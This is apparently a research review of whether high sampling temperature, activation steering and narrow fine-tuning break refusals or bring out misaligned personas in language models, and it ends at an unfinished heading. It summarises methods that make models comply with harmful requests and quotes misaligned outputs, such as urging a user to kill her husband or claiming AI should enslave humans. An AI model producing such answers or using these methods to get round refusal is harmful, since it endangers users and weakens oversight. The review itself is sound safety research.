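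Other researchers found little or no effect. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B before and after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. They gave each model the 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench test set at temperatures 0 and 0.7. Llama complied more often on average at 0.7, but the results for copies fine-tuned with different random seeds overlapped, so a researcher with only one copy might have concluded the opposite. In the most extreme case, copies of Llama fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds complied with anywhere from 73% to 82% of the requests. For Mistral, temperature had no discernible effect. Fraser and colleagues add that earlier work found that the choice between greedy and random decoding mattered less than details such as the system prompt, though they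 call for more research.

These weak effects are compatible with the larger ones at temperature 2.0. A temperature of 0.7 makes the most likely word more likely than it is at temperature 1. In the two-word example, the refusal share rises from 98% to 99.6%, and the min-p rule that Fraser and colleagues used would remove the compliant word, so the result should be almost the same as greedy decoding. Many of their fine-tuned models also granted most requests already. Sampling can then add refusals as well as remove them, and the changes may partly cancel out. DeepSeek's result as a trading agent shows that moderate temperatures can still have a large effect, perhaps because its options were much closer to equally likely.

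### Whether the character changes

These studies count lost refusals, unsafe responses to harmful prompts, or violations in a scenario that encourages them. Any of these could rise while the model keeps its ordinary assistant persona. None of the studies measures unprompted misalignment across temperatures.

A smaller result from Howard and colleagues comes closest to testing for a change of character. For prompts that each model had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, only 0.7% to 1.4% of samples at temperature 2.0 were harmful, so raising the temperature did not make the models broadly dangerous. But some of those prompts were harmful requests that the model had handled safely, and the judges were looking for unsafe content, such as help with a crime, rather than hostile attitudes. Selecting only prompts with harmless first answers also guarantees some apparent increase, because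 the judges sometimes make mistakes and later answers can't be rated any better than the first. The figure may therefore overstate the effect of temperature, and we can't tell from it whether any of the harmful answers came from a different character.

Betley and colleagues found no misaligned answers from the original GPT-4o, but they sampled only at temperature 1. If hostile openings were very rare, they would have needed a great many samples to see one.

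The refusal view best fits the evidence on harmful compliance. The failures mostly begin with the opening words, many refusals remain, though in unusual wording, and the rest of the model's behaviour seems to change little. Noise alone does not explain the results, because many of the answers that replace refusals are coherent. It is still unknown whether temperature can also bring out a latent hostile persona.

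An experiment could test whether temperature and truncation bring out harmful answers in a normally trained model. Researchers would ask the model several hundred harmless questions on unrelated subjects and a set of harmful requests, sampling at several temperatures with and without truncation. Judges would score harm and coherence separately, without knowing which temperature produced each answer. As a check on the judges, the researchers would include answers from a copy of the model fine-tuned on insecure code, since such fine-tuning is known to produce misaligned answers. If one answer in 1,000 were hostile, 3,000 samples would have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

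The most informative conditions would change the temperature partway through an answer. One would sample the first few tokens at a high temperature and then switch to greedy decoding, and another would start greedily and raise the temperature afterwards. If a high temperature selects a hostile character, using it only for the opening should produce coherent hostile answers to harmless questions almost as often as using it throughout. If it only weakens refusal, using it for the opening should change only the answers to harmful requests. If hostile remarks are just noise, they should become more common the longer the high temperature lasts and mostly disappear with truncated sampling.

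The researchers would also need to follow any hostile answers with unrelated harmless questions and decode the replies greedily. A model might stay hostile for a while by copying the tone of the conversation, so they should also compare hostile answers from separate conversations. If the same values and aims recurred, that would be good evidence of a latent persona. If each answer expressed a different attitude, the model would more likely be producing isolated hostile text.

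## What activation steering brings out

Unlike temperature, steering changes a model's predictions, so a steered model can write things that the unsteered model would almost never write at any usable temperature. This makes steering a more powerful way to look for latent personas, but the results are harder to interpret because some of the content may come from the vector rather than the model.

### Random vectors and harmless features

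Korznikov and colleagues tested how easily steering breaks refusal when the vector isn't designed to break it. They used 100 harmful requests in ten categories, and the unsteered models refused every request. They steered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Falcon 3 7B with 1,000 random directions each, trying every direction on every request. In Llama, they also tried 1,000 SAE features.

In the ICLR 2026 version of the study, Korznikov and colleagues report that random steering raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%. On average, Llama complied 4.6% of the time under random steering and Qwen 3.8%. The 13% matches Llama's rate on fraud requests, while its rate on requests for sexual content was 0.1%.

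SAE features also averaged 4.6% in Llama. Of the 1,000 features, 817 got the model to comply with at least one harmful request, and 353 with at least five. The most effective ones had innocent labels, such as "brand identity" and "providing a list of options". The features and random directions acted at different depths in the network, so comparing their averages is inexact. In a test on a single request at the same depth and strength, features raised compliance by 1 to 4 percentage points more than random directions did. But random directions still caused much of the same harm, so a feature's label is a poor guide to whether it is safe to use.

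The 2025 version of the study gave a higher range, 2–27%, seemingly mainly because the steering was stronger. In that version's test of random vectors on all 100 requests, the researchers steered Llama and Qwen about three times as strongly as in the later version, and at a shallower depth. For the later version, they chose strengths that left the models' general abilities mostly intact; Llama lost less than 1% on a broad test of knowledge. The lower figures are more relevant to ordinary use, because developers who steer a model want it to keep working. Stronger steering can still do more damage, and in the later version the strongest random steering made Llama comply with one request 18% of the time.

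The judge model seems to have been fairly reliable when it labelled an answer harmful. People checked 100 such answers and agreed with 94 of the labels. They did not check the answers it had labelled safe, so it may have missed some harmful ones.

The sample answers still sound like the usual Assistant. When the researchers steered Llama with the "brand identity" feature and asked for a scam email, its answer opened with a disclaimer that it would not really write one, then gave one as a sample. Llama presented other harmful answers as fiction or educational examples. This suggests refusal failed while the Assistant persona stayed in place, although a few selected answers are weak evidence. The main experiment can't show whether the persona changed either, because every request was harmful.

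### Whether closeness to the refusal direction explains the effect

If one direction controls refusal, perhaps the successful random vectors happened to point against it. Korznikov and colleagues reject this explanation, partly because very few random vectors could do so by chance. In a space with $d$ dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction $v$ and a fixed direction $\hat{r}$ is approximately

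$$\cos(v,\hat{r}) \sim N\!\left(0,\tfrac{1}{d}\right)$$

Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the typical similarity is about 1/64, or 0.016. The chance of a similarity above 0.1 or below -0.1 is less than one in a billion. Yet random vectors unlocked an average of between four and five of the 100 requests. If only one vector in 1,000 worked and it unlocked every request, the average would be 0.1 requests.

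The researchers also found that harmful SAE features had close to zero similarity to the refusal direction. A vector that got the model to comply with one request seldom worked on another, and it was often barely more likely than average to work on a request in a different category.

The argument from chance is weaker than it looks, because a vector can reduce refusal without pointing mostly against it. At the steering strength used in the later tests, a typical random vector moves the activation along the refusal direction by about 1% of the activation's length. Half of the vectors move it away from refusal, and a small shift might be enough to make the model comply with a request it only just refuses.

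The failure to carry over is harder to explain away. Suppose the model refuses request $i$ whenever its activation $x_i$ satisfies

$$\hat{r}^{\top}x_i + \alpha\,\hat{r}^{\top}v > \tau$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering strength and $\tau$ is a fixed threshold. The second term is the same for every request, so a vector that unlocks a firmly refused request should also unlock every request that the model refuses less firmly. Korznikov and colleagues found only a slight tendency of this kind. Random vectors must therefore affect different requests in different ways, and a single threshold at the point of steering cannot be the main explanation.

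A random vector could be unrelated to the refusal direction where it is added and still weaken that direction at later layers. Zhong and Li (2026) found some evidence of such an effect in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, using a vector for a compliant persona. The vector's similarity to the refusal direction was only −0.18 in Llama 3.1 8B, but steering with it cut refusals of 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%. Adding the refusal direction back at two later layers restored refusals to 65.5%.

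Zhong and Li also removed the persona direction from the activations at various depths. Removing it at the same layer where they had added it restored refusals to 96.8%, but this mostly undoes the steering. Removing it two layers later is a better test, and that restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there left them at 1.6%. So the persona vector acts through something that later layers still use. But a similarity of −0.18 is more than ten times the size a random vector would typically have, so some of the effect may be direct cancellation of refusal. The experiment also didn't test steering with a random vector.

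For the contrastive vectors that Li and colleagues tested, overlap with the refusal direction did predict how dangerous the steering was. This is compatible with the results from random vectors, which hardly differ in their overlap with refusal. Contrastive vectors differ a lot, so other causes can explain more of the variation among random vectors. A direct test would compare random vectors that point slightly against refusal with those that point slightly towards it. If both groups made the model comply with about as many requests it would otherwise refuse, overlap at the point of steering would not matter.

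Korznikov and colleagues have a good case against the simplest form of the refusal explanation, but they have not shown that anything other than refusal failed. They found that random steering worked best in the early and middle layers and much less well in late ones, and they suggest that it interferes with the calculation that leads to a refusal. If so, there could be many ways to stop an assistant from refusing, none of which would require changing its character.

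### Steering with the difference between two models

A vector taken from a misaligned model is more likely to change the character than a random one. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5 27B on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then gave the same 6,000 coding requests, without the answers, to the original and fine-tuned models and averaged the difference in activations:

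$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\bar{h}^{\text{fine-tuned}}_i - \bar{h}^{\text{original}}_i\right)$$

Here $\bar{h}_i$ is the average activation over the tokens of request $i$, and $N$ is the number of requests. Because both models read the same text, the subtraction leaves the average change that fine-tuning made to the activations. The researchers added this vector to the original model's activations while it read a new request and wrote the first few tokens of its answer.

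The models were tested on two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT (313 requests in six categories) and HEx-PHI (300 requests in ten). An answer counted only if it was judged both harmful and coherent, on two separate scores.

| Qwen3.5 27B | StrongREJECT | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | 19.8% | 28.7% |
| Original, steered with the insecure-code vector | 23.3% | 35.3% |
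| Fine-tuned on secure code | 9.9% | 15.0% |
| Original, steered with the secure-code vector | 0% | 0% |

Across the 16 categories, the steered model helped with requests unrelated to programming, such as those about disinformation and illegal goods. Steering also produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning did in the five other models the researchers tested.

The exact rates are uncertain, however. Cao and colleagues also report 33.5% on StrongREJECT for what appears to be the same steering set-up, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the ten-point gap between the two figures. The steered model leads the fine-tuned one by only 3.5 points on that test, so the lead may not be real.

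The steered model's harmful answers also contained less unnecessary code. On StrongREJECT prompts, they averaged 11 on a 0-to-100 scale for such code, compared with 40 for the fine-tuned model's answers. For example, the fine-tuned model answered one request for fake reviews with code for a web page. The averaged vector seems to have carried over the willingness to help with harmful requests better than the habit of writing code.

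The secure-code vector is a useful control because it came from the same procedure with harmless data. Adding it did not make the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. But the researchers did not match its length to that of the insecure-code vector, so it may have had no such effect because it changed the activations less. It also failed to reproduce the harm that secure-code fine-tuning caused, so the difference in activations can miss part of what training does.

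Another of their experiments comes closer to controlling for vector length. The researchers built vectors from the main directions along which the activation differences varied, and rescaled each to the full vector's length. A vector built from only one of these directions produced no harmful answers on StrongREJECT, while one built from ten produced 13.4%, so length alone does not cause the effect. These vectors were not random, though, and Korznikov and colleagues' results suggest that random ones might have overcome some refusals.

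Cao and colleagues call the result emergent misalignment, but both of their test sets consist of harmful requests, so they measured how often the model complied with those requests. A vector that only weakened refusal could produce the same figures across all 16 categories. By contrast, Betley and colleagues' insecure-code models typically refused harmful requests.

The tone of one steered answer is also consistent with a failure of refusal. A user asked how to drive people off social media if they discuss their mental health. The fine-tuned model refused, while the steered model listed ways to discredit them and then advised the user to respect their privacy. A malicious character might add that advice as a pretence, but the ordinary Assistant would add it too. The researchers would have to give the steered model harmless questions to show that its character had changed.

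### Steering strength and loss of coherence

People often choose a steering strength by trial and error, as *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) points out, so it matters how quickly the effects grow. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) finds that, over a moderate range, strength has a roughly linear effect on the log odds of a behaviour:

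$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\alpha$$

where $p$ is the probability of the behaviour, $\alpha$ is the strength, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Each equal increase in strength multiplies the odds by the same factor, which gives an S-shaped curve. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 0.1% of the time and each step multiplies the odds by ten. The rate rises to about 1% after one step, 9% after two and 50% after three. Someone who tested only the first step might think that the vector was safe.

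Cao and colleagues' results follow this pattern at first. In a separate test from the one in the table, they steered Qwen3.5 27B at relative strengths of 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 5. On StrongREJECT, coherent harmful answers rose from 0.3% at strength 1 to 8.6% at strength 2 and 37.4% at strength 2.5. The odds grew about 29-fold over the first step, so the formula predicts about 5.4-fold growth over the next half step. The actual growth was 6.3-fold. The agreement may be partly luck, because the 0.3% represents a single harmful answer.

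The rate then fell to 12.8% at strength 3 and 0% at strength 5, because fewer answers were coherent and not because the model had become safer. All 313 answers were coherent at strength 1, but only 63 were at strength 3 and four at strength 5, where much of the output was stray formatting markers or almost empty. Of the 63 coherent answers at strength 3, 40 (63%) were harmful, so the model was still likely to comply when it wrote a sensible answer.

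Falcon had a similar peak in Korznikov and colleagues' tests. Its compliance with one request reached 3% under moderate random steering, then fell when stronger steering made the answers incoherent, because the judge counted incoherent answers as safe. Llama also gave many unusable answers when Zhong and Li applied the compliant-persona vector. Only 42.2% were coherent compliance, and 56.2% were degenerate. Anyone who looked only at the refusal rate would greatly overestimate how much usable help the model gave.

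Some steering methods damage ordinary answers too. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested several kinds of behaviour and found an average coherence of 49.3 out of 100 under steering. Researchers therefore need to find steering strengths that change the behaviour but keep the answers coherent.

### Whether the effects spread across subjects

Researchers appear to disagree about whether steering causes broad misalignment. Korznikov and colleagues found that a vector that got a model to comply with one request seldom worked for others. But Dunefsky and Cohan found that a vector made from a single harmful example could affect answers on unrelated subjects.

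*One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* (Dunefsky, 2025) describes experiments of this kind on Qwen 2.5 Coder 14B. For each of four kinds of code, Dunefsky used optimisation to find a vector that made the model write one particular piece of malicious code. The vectors often made the model refuse, so he added a second vector that suppressed refusal. He then asked the eight harmless questions from the original study of emergent misalignment, sampled 150 to 200 answers to each, and discarded incoherent answers and refusals.

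The steered answers were much more likely to be rated harmful than the unsteered model's. Dunefsky also counted words in 100 unfiltered answers to a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. "Suppress" appeared in 3 to 19 answers, depending on the vector, but never in the unsteered model's answers. It was also absent when he used only the anti-refusal vector, which caused far less misalignment overall. This is good evidence that losing refusal was not enough to cause the change.

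The vector against refusal had some effect on its own, though. With that vector alone, the word "nurturing" appeared in 26 of 100 answers to a question about gender roles, compared with none without steering. Such an answer is not necessarily misaligned, but the result suggests that suppressing refusal can also change how a model answers questions it would not have refused.

The studies measured different things, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether success on one harmful request carried over to another, while Dunefsky tested whether training a vector on malicious code changed answers to harmless questions.

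The studies also built their vectors differently. A random vector that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse has no built-in connection with harm, so it may not work on the next request. Dunefsky's procedure selected a vector because it led the model to write malicious code. He suggests that a single vector has too little capacity to learn a very specific response, so the procedure tends to find a more general one. Cao and colleagues averaged over thousands of requests, which should remove much of what was specific to any one request. They, too, think that differences in construction may partly explain the conflicting results.

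That explanation is plausible, but no one has tested it by comparing the three kinds of vector directly. An experimenter could apply random, optimised and model-difference vectors of equal length to the same model, then measure how often it complies with harmful requests and how it answers harmless questions. If the way the vectors are made explains the disagreement, the random ones should make the model comply with scattered requests it would otherwise refuse, without changing its answers to harmless questions. The other two kinds should have broader effects.

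### Which studies used the necessary controls

Four controls would distinguish a change of character from simpler explanations: random vectors of equal size, harmless questions, coherence scores and a dose-response curve. The curve plots the effect against steering strength, so that conclusions don't rest on one badly chosen strength.

| Study | Random vectors of equal size | Harmless questions | Coherence | Several strengths |
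|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | Yes | No | Counted incoherent answers as safe | Yes, on one request |
| Zhong and Li, refusal tests | Only when removing a direction | No | Yes | No |
| Cao and colleagues | No, but some other vectors of equal size | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dunefsky | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, with one vector and one question |

Dunefsky's experiment had no random-vector control, which matters because random steering can occasionally affect harmless answers too, as it did in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. Dunefsky's effects look too large and too specific for random steering to explain all of them, but only a control with random vectors of the same size could show how much it explains.

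### Revealing a character or inserting one

Steering leaves a model's weights unchanged, so the network must already be able to turn the altered activations into harmful text. This proves that the model has that ability, but not that it has a latent persona. A steering vector can also bring in information from outside the model, especially if it was optimised or taken from a fine-tuned model.

The clearest evidence comes from Dunefsky's test of different steering strengths. At low strengths, most answers to the question about ruling the world stayed aligned. At moderate strengths, more of them described things like suppressing dissent. The single coding example had nothing to do with political repression, so the model must have supplied that connection from what it already knew. At high strengths, the model wrote code, talked about hacking and kept mentioning a "flag", probably an allusion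 to a type of cybersecurity exercise. The code and hacking closely matched what the vector had been optimised to produce, so strong steering seems to have mostly inserted the vector's content rather than revealed something in the model.

It is less clear that the model revealed a single character. When it was asked whom to invite to dinner, one of the four vectors made it mention Hitler 17 times in 100, while each of the others did so once. The similarities between the vectors were also modest, from 0.22 to 0.37. *Convergent linear representations of emergent misalignment* likewise describes separate directions for misalignment about gender, medicine and money, taken from a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Steering the original model with them can produce narrower kinds of bad behaviour than steering with the general misalignment direction. These results fit better with a set of related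 traits that steering can combine in different ways than with a single villainous character.

Model-difference vectors are weaker evidence that a behaviour was already present in the original model, because fine-tuning might have created the behaviour that the vector adds. However, the original's later layers could use the vector even though they had never been trained on the insecure code. *Emergent misalignment on a budget* finds that vectors from narrowly fine-tuned copies of Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B only partly reproduce the copies' misalignment in the original. Fine-tuning must therefore do something that adding a single direction does not capture. It may teach the model new behaviour or change when the model uses traits it already had.

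## What narrow fine-tuning brings out

Fine-tuning provides the best evidence of unprompted misalignment, because most studies of it ask the fine-tuned models harmless questions.

### The insecure-code experiment

This line of research began with the insecure-code experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on replies consisting only of code with an undisclosed security hole. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new coding requests.

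The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what to do about boredom or how to make money quickly. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time. These included advice to a user fed up with their husband to consider having him killed, and a claim that AI should enslave humans. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time after the same kind of training, while weaker models such as GPT-3.5 hardly ever did.

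Three control models show which part of the training mattered. On the eight questions, Evans reports, all three had essentially no misalignment.

| Training data | Possible cause that the control tests | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | – | 20% |
| Secure code | Any further training on code | Almost none |
| Insecure code that the user asks for, for example to teach a class | The code itself | Almost none |
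| Agreement to harmful requests | Loss of refusal | Almost none |

The teaching control is the most informative, because only the apparent reason for writing the code changes.

The insecure-code model also mostly refused harmful requests, so it did not behave like a model with refusal removed. Later studies mostly found the same. Rao, Gong and colleagues (*An Emergent Mirage*, 2026) trained Qwen 2.5 14B on risky financial advice and reproduced the misaligned answers to harmless questions, but saw no strong effect on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. An exception is Cao and colleagues' Qwen3.5 27B, which refused less after fine-tuning. However, training on secure code also weakened its refusals, so much of the loss may come from fine-tuning of any kind.

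### Bad advice instead of bad code

Models fine-tuned on code sometimes answer ordinary questions with more code, which makes their character harder to study. Turner and colleagues instead used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. According to Betley and colleagues, these datasets produced misalignment rates of up to 40%, and the effect appeared in chat models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters and when only a single rank-one adapter was trained.

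Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice misaligned it about equally whichever of the eight fields it came from, and more than fine-tuning on insecure code did. They attributed the difference to how they generated the advice, rather than to anything special about code. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice, which is a practical problem because a person checking the data is more likely to miss subtle errors.

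Vetter and colleagues trained four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and, as a control, trained copies on good advice in the same field. The models trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 16.7% to 35.0% of the time, compared with 0% to 0.4% for the controls. Training a model to give advice therefore does not by itself cause the misalignment.

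### Chosen questions and formats

Sceptics object that the early rates depended on which questions the researchers chose. Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* points out.

Format also affects how much misalignment appears. When Betley and colleagues required answers as Python code, misalignment rose in every insecure-code model, including some that had shown none before. They also trained GPT-4o on number sequences that another copy had written under an instruction to be evil. The sequences contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and misalignment was strongest when the test questions had the same structure as the training prompts. The advice datasets may produce high rates of misalignment for a similar reason, because the test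 questions also come from people who want advice, and bad marital advice is more similar to bad medical advice than to insecure code.

Scoring adds more uncertainty. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different judge models and cut-off rules, and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on odd but harmless data, and found that 5.9% of answers were misaligned after training on unpopular tastes in art and 4.5% after training on toilet-related themes. A rate of about 5% after training on harmful data is therefore weak evidence that the harm in the data caused the misalignment.

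The teaching control has not always reduced misalignment either. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Qwen 2.5 14B gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The study found a small difference in the expected direction in the first training step, but this difference did not appear in the model's answers.

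The best reply is that the effect also appears on a much larger set of questions with matched controls. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets each. They tested the models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, and left out any item from the same field as the training data. For each behaviour $b$, they measured

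$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b' - r_b}{1 - r_b}$$

where $r_b$ and $r_b'$ are the rates before and after fine-tuning. The score is the share of the remaining room for bad behaviour that the model used up. If a model deceives 60% of the time before training and 76% afterwards, the score is 0.16/0.40, or 0.4.

| Model | Average score | Change in refusal rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | −6.3 |
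| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | −2.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | +2.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | −1.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.0 |

Copies trained on good answers to the same prompts scored close to zero, so neither the test items nor fine-tuning in general explains the scores. Refusal rates changed little, and in three models they rose. However, some test items are harmful requests, such as requests for malware, so the average mixes harmful compliance with unprompted misalignment. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on ability tests, which may have inflated its score.

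The sceptics are right about the original insecure-code dataset, though. Fine-tuning these eight models on it produced, on average, no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions. The effect is real, but its size depends heavily on the model, the data and the test, and 20% is not typical of fine-tuning on insecure code.

The two newest models changed least, but this is weak evidence that newer models are safer. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their adapters had little influence on Qwen3.8 because the adapters left an important part of its unusual architecture untouched.

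### Why models learn the general lesson

Models fine-tuned only on bad medical advice often learn to give bad advice on other subjects too. The question is why, since a model could fit the same training data by giving bad advice only about medicine.

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, presented at ICLR 2026, compares the narrow and general solutions. The researchers found that a model can learn the narrow solution if they add a KL divergence penalty, which discourages changes to the model's predictions. They then represented each solution as a direction in the model's activations. The general solution fitted the training data better, held up better when they disturbed it, and had more influence on the model's predictions for pre-training text. Ordinary training therefore tends to find the general solution, which is easier to reach and more stable.

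In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to find a narrow solution by changing only the learning schedule, which sets the size of each training step. According to the paper's ICML abstract, they tested 29 schedules on one model and dataset, and none let the model learn the training data as well while behaving better elsewhere. Using only the model's activations on particular questions before fine-tuning, the researchers could also predict how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. How the bad behaviour spreads therefore depends partly on how the model already represents the questions.

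Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular pattern in this spread. They trained five models to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or to be sycophantic, using many different training settings. The rate of the behaviour outside the training field followed the rate inside it:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

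Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope $\beta$ measures how quickly the behaviour spreads as the model learns it. For any pair of fields, different models fell on roughly the same line. When the researchers predicted a model's results from the other models alone, the line explained a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice.

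Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the size of the adapter mostly moved a model along the line. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues finding no better schedule. Changing which layers were trained changed the slope. For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. If $\alpha$ were, say, −1 in both cases, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 98% of the time would give unsafe repair advice about 60% of the time with the steeper slope and 40% with the shallower one.

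This pattern counts against the idea that training switches on a complete reckless character, because a model can learn to be reckless about medicine while staying more careful about repairs. But all the test questions for the unsafe persona were requests for advice, so although the line predicts how recklessness spreads between kinds of advice, it may not predict other behavior, such as when a model will start praising dictators.

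### Features and texts about villains

If fine-tuning draws on characters from pre-training, traces of those characters should appear in the model and in its pre-training text. Vetter and colleagues looked in both places. In each of their four models, they used a sparse autoencoder to find the 200 features whose activation rose most after training on harmful advice compared with good advice. They read the features' labels, chose the 25 to 39 that seemed most relevant, and amplified each one in a model without the harmful training.

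Of the 126 features tested, 25 caused misalignment. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers to 62% of harmless questions, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Turning some features down in the misaligned models cut their rates of misaligned answers to around 1%.

The 62% is the best result from a search over features and steering strengths, so it is probably a little too high. But the researchers ran a similar search on 50 features per model, drawn at random from the same 200. Those features averaged only 0.06% to 0.20%, while the selected ones averaged 2.2% to 4.6%. Korznikov and colleagues found that random directions and features with innocent labels could make models comply with harmful requests. Together, the two results suggest that many disturbances can break refusal, but few can make a model hostile when nobody has asked for harm.

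The Gemma 3 feature less clearly represents a character of the model's own. It normally activates on prompts that try to put a chatbot into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode, so amplifying it may have much the same effect as asking the model to play an evil chatbot. The steered model's responses did describe it as a harmful assistant, and they sometimes included a note that its cruel suggestions were hypothetical.

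Vetter and colleagues then ranked a million web pages by how strongly they activated 23 of the features that caused misalignment. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, stories about domination and control, and sarcastic opinion pieces. If these texts had taught the models their hostile characters, training on them again might bring the characters out. The researchers tested this with three kinds of training data:

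- With the raw pages as answers, the models often produced text that looked like web pages instead of answering questions.
- With the pages tidied up and matched to suitable questions, misalignment never rose above 4.6%, and in that case 32% of the answers were incoherent.
- With new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote on the themes of the pages, misalignment reached 10.4% in Gemma 3 and 10.8% in Gemma 2, with less than 10% of answers incoherent.

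The pages' themes did matter. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions and answers from randomly chosen pages instead, Gemma 3's rate under the same training settings was 4.0%.

These results weaken the simplest version of the dormant-character explanation, on which any strong reminder of a villain should bring out that character. They count less against the selection view as Marks and colleagues state it, on which an answer favours a cruel character only if a kind one would be less likely to give it. A kind assistant can reproduce a web page about a villain just as well as a cruel one can, so reproducing the page is weak evidence of the assistant's character, while giving bad advice to a trusting user is strong evidence. Vetter and colleagues similarly suggest that fine-tuning attaches a persona from pre-training to the assistant's role.

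That reply is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the results. The tidied pages also made the models too incoherent for a good test. AI-written text might have some other property that makes it effective, so a fairer test would use bad advice that people had written as answers to real questions. It is also uncertain whether these pages taught the models anything, because the developers have not published their training data and Vetter and colleagues had to use a similar public collection.

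### Different personas from different data

If every harmful dataset brought out the same persona, the resulting models should behave alike and describe themselves alike. Weckauff and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B on each of six datasets. They asked each fine-tuned model 350 questions, ten times each, and counted the questions that drew at least one harmful answer. They then showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more, repeating this 150 times.

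| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical and sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The researchers call the models in the first row coherent personas and the others inverted personas. The harm figures overstate how consistently harmful the models were, because a model with an independent 20% chance of answering harmfully each time would reach 89% on this measure.

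The same split appeared when the models had to pick their own answer from a pair. The financial-advice model picked its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was among its most harmful, but tended to pick the other one when its own was harmless. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97% of the time when it was harmless and only 14% of the time when it was among its most harmful.

An inverted persona could be a liar who pretends to be good, or a model that still describes itself as the ordinary Assistant. The insecure-code model's 14% is far below the 50% that guessing would give, so it must be able to tell its harmful answers from the alternatives, but both kinds of model would reject the harmful answers. Weckauff and colleagues' preliminary analysis of activations fits the second reading, because the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were almost at right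 angles in every model. This suggests that training can change what a model does while mostly leaving its self-description unchanged. The split between coherent and inverted personas may also have little to do with subject matter. The three coherent personas all came from one research group's datasets, so the way that group wrote its examples could be responsible.

Domingues and colleagues found similar variety in behaviour. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the eight standard questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours, most often deception. For example, one model might lie more while another discriminates more. The standard rate correlates with the average score at 0.84, so it is a good guide to how much a model has changed overall, but not to its new character.

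In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning changes a model's character, a hidden quantity that affects its answers on every subject. They generated answers to the same questions about health, careers and car repair in an evil, a sycophantic or a hallucinating character. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, fine-tuned on these answers, showed the trained character in other fields too. The evil versions did about as well as before on a broad test of knowledge, so a general loss of ability does not explain their behaviour.

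For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on Wang and colleagues' incorrect advice. This training produced almost no misalignment and lowered the models' scores on the knowledge test. Su and colleagues conclude that the character behind the data matters more than the errors in it.

Su and colleagues' main result is less surprising than emergent misalignment because the training answers already expressed an evil character. The model had to carry malice from one subject to another, but did not have to infer it from indirect evidence such as security flaws in code. The near-zero result for incorrect advice conflicts with the high rates that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o. Su and colleagues used smaller models and counted only clear malice or encouragement of illegal or unethical acts, which may explain part of the difference. Their results show that fine-tuning can spread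 a character across subjects, but do not show that the model had that character before fine-tuning.

### Training a model against its own beliefs

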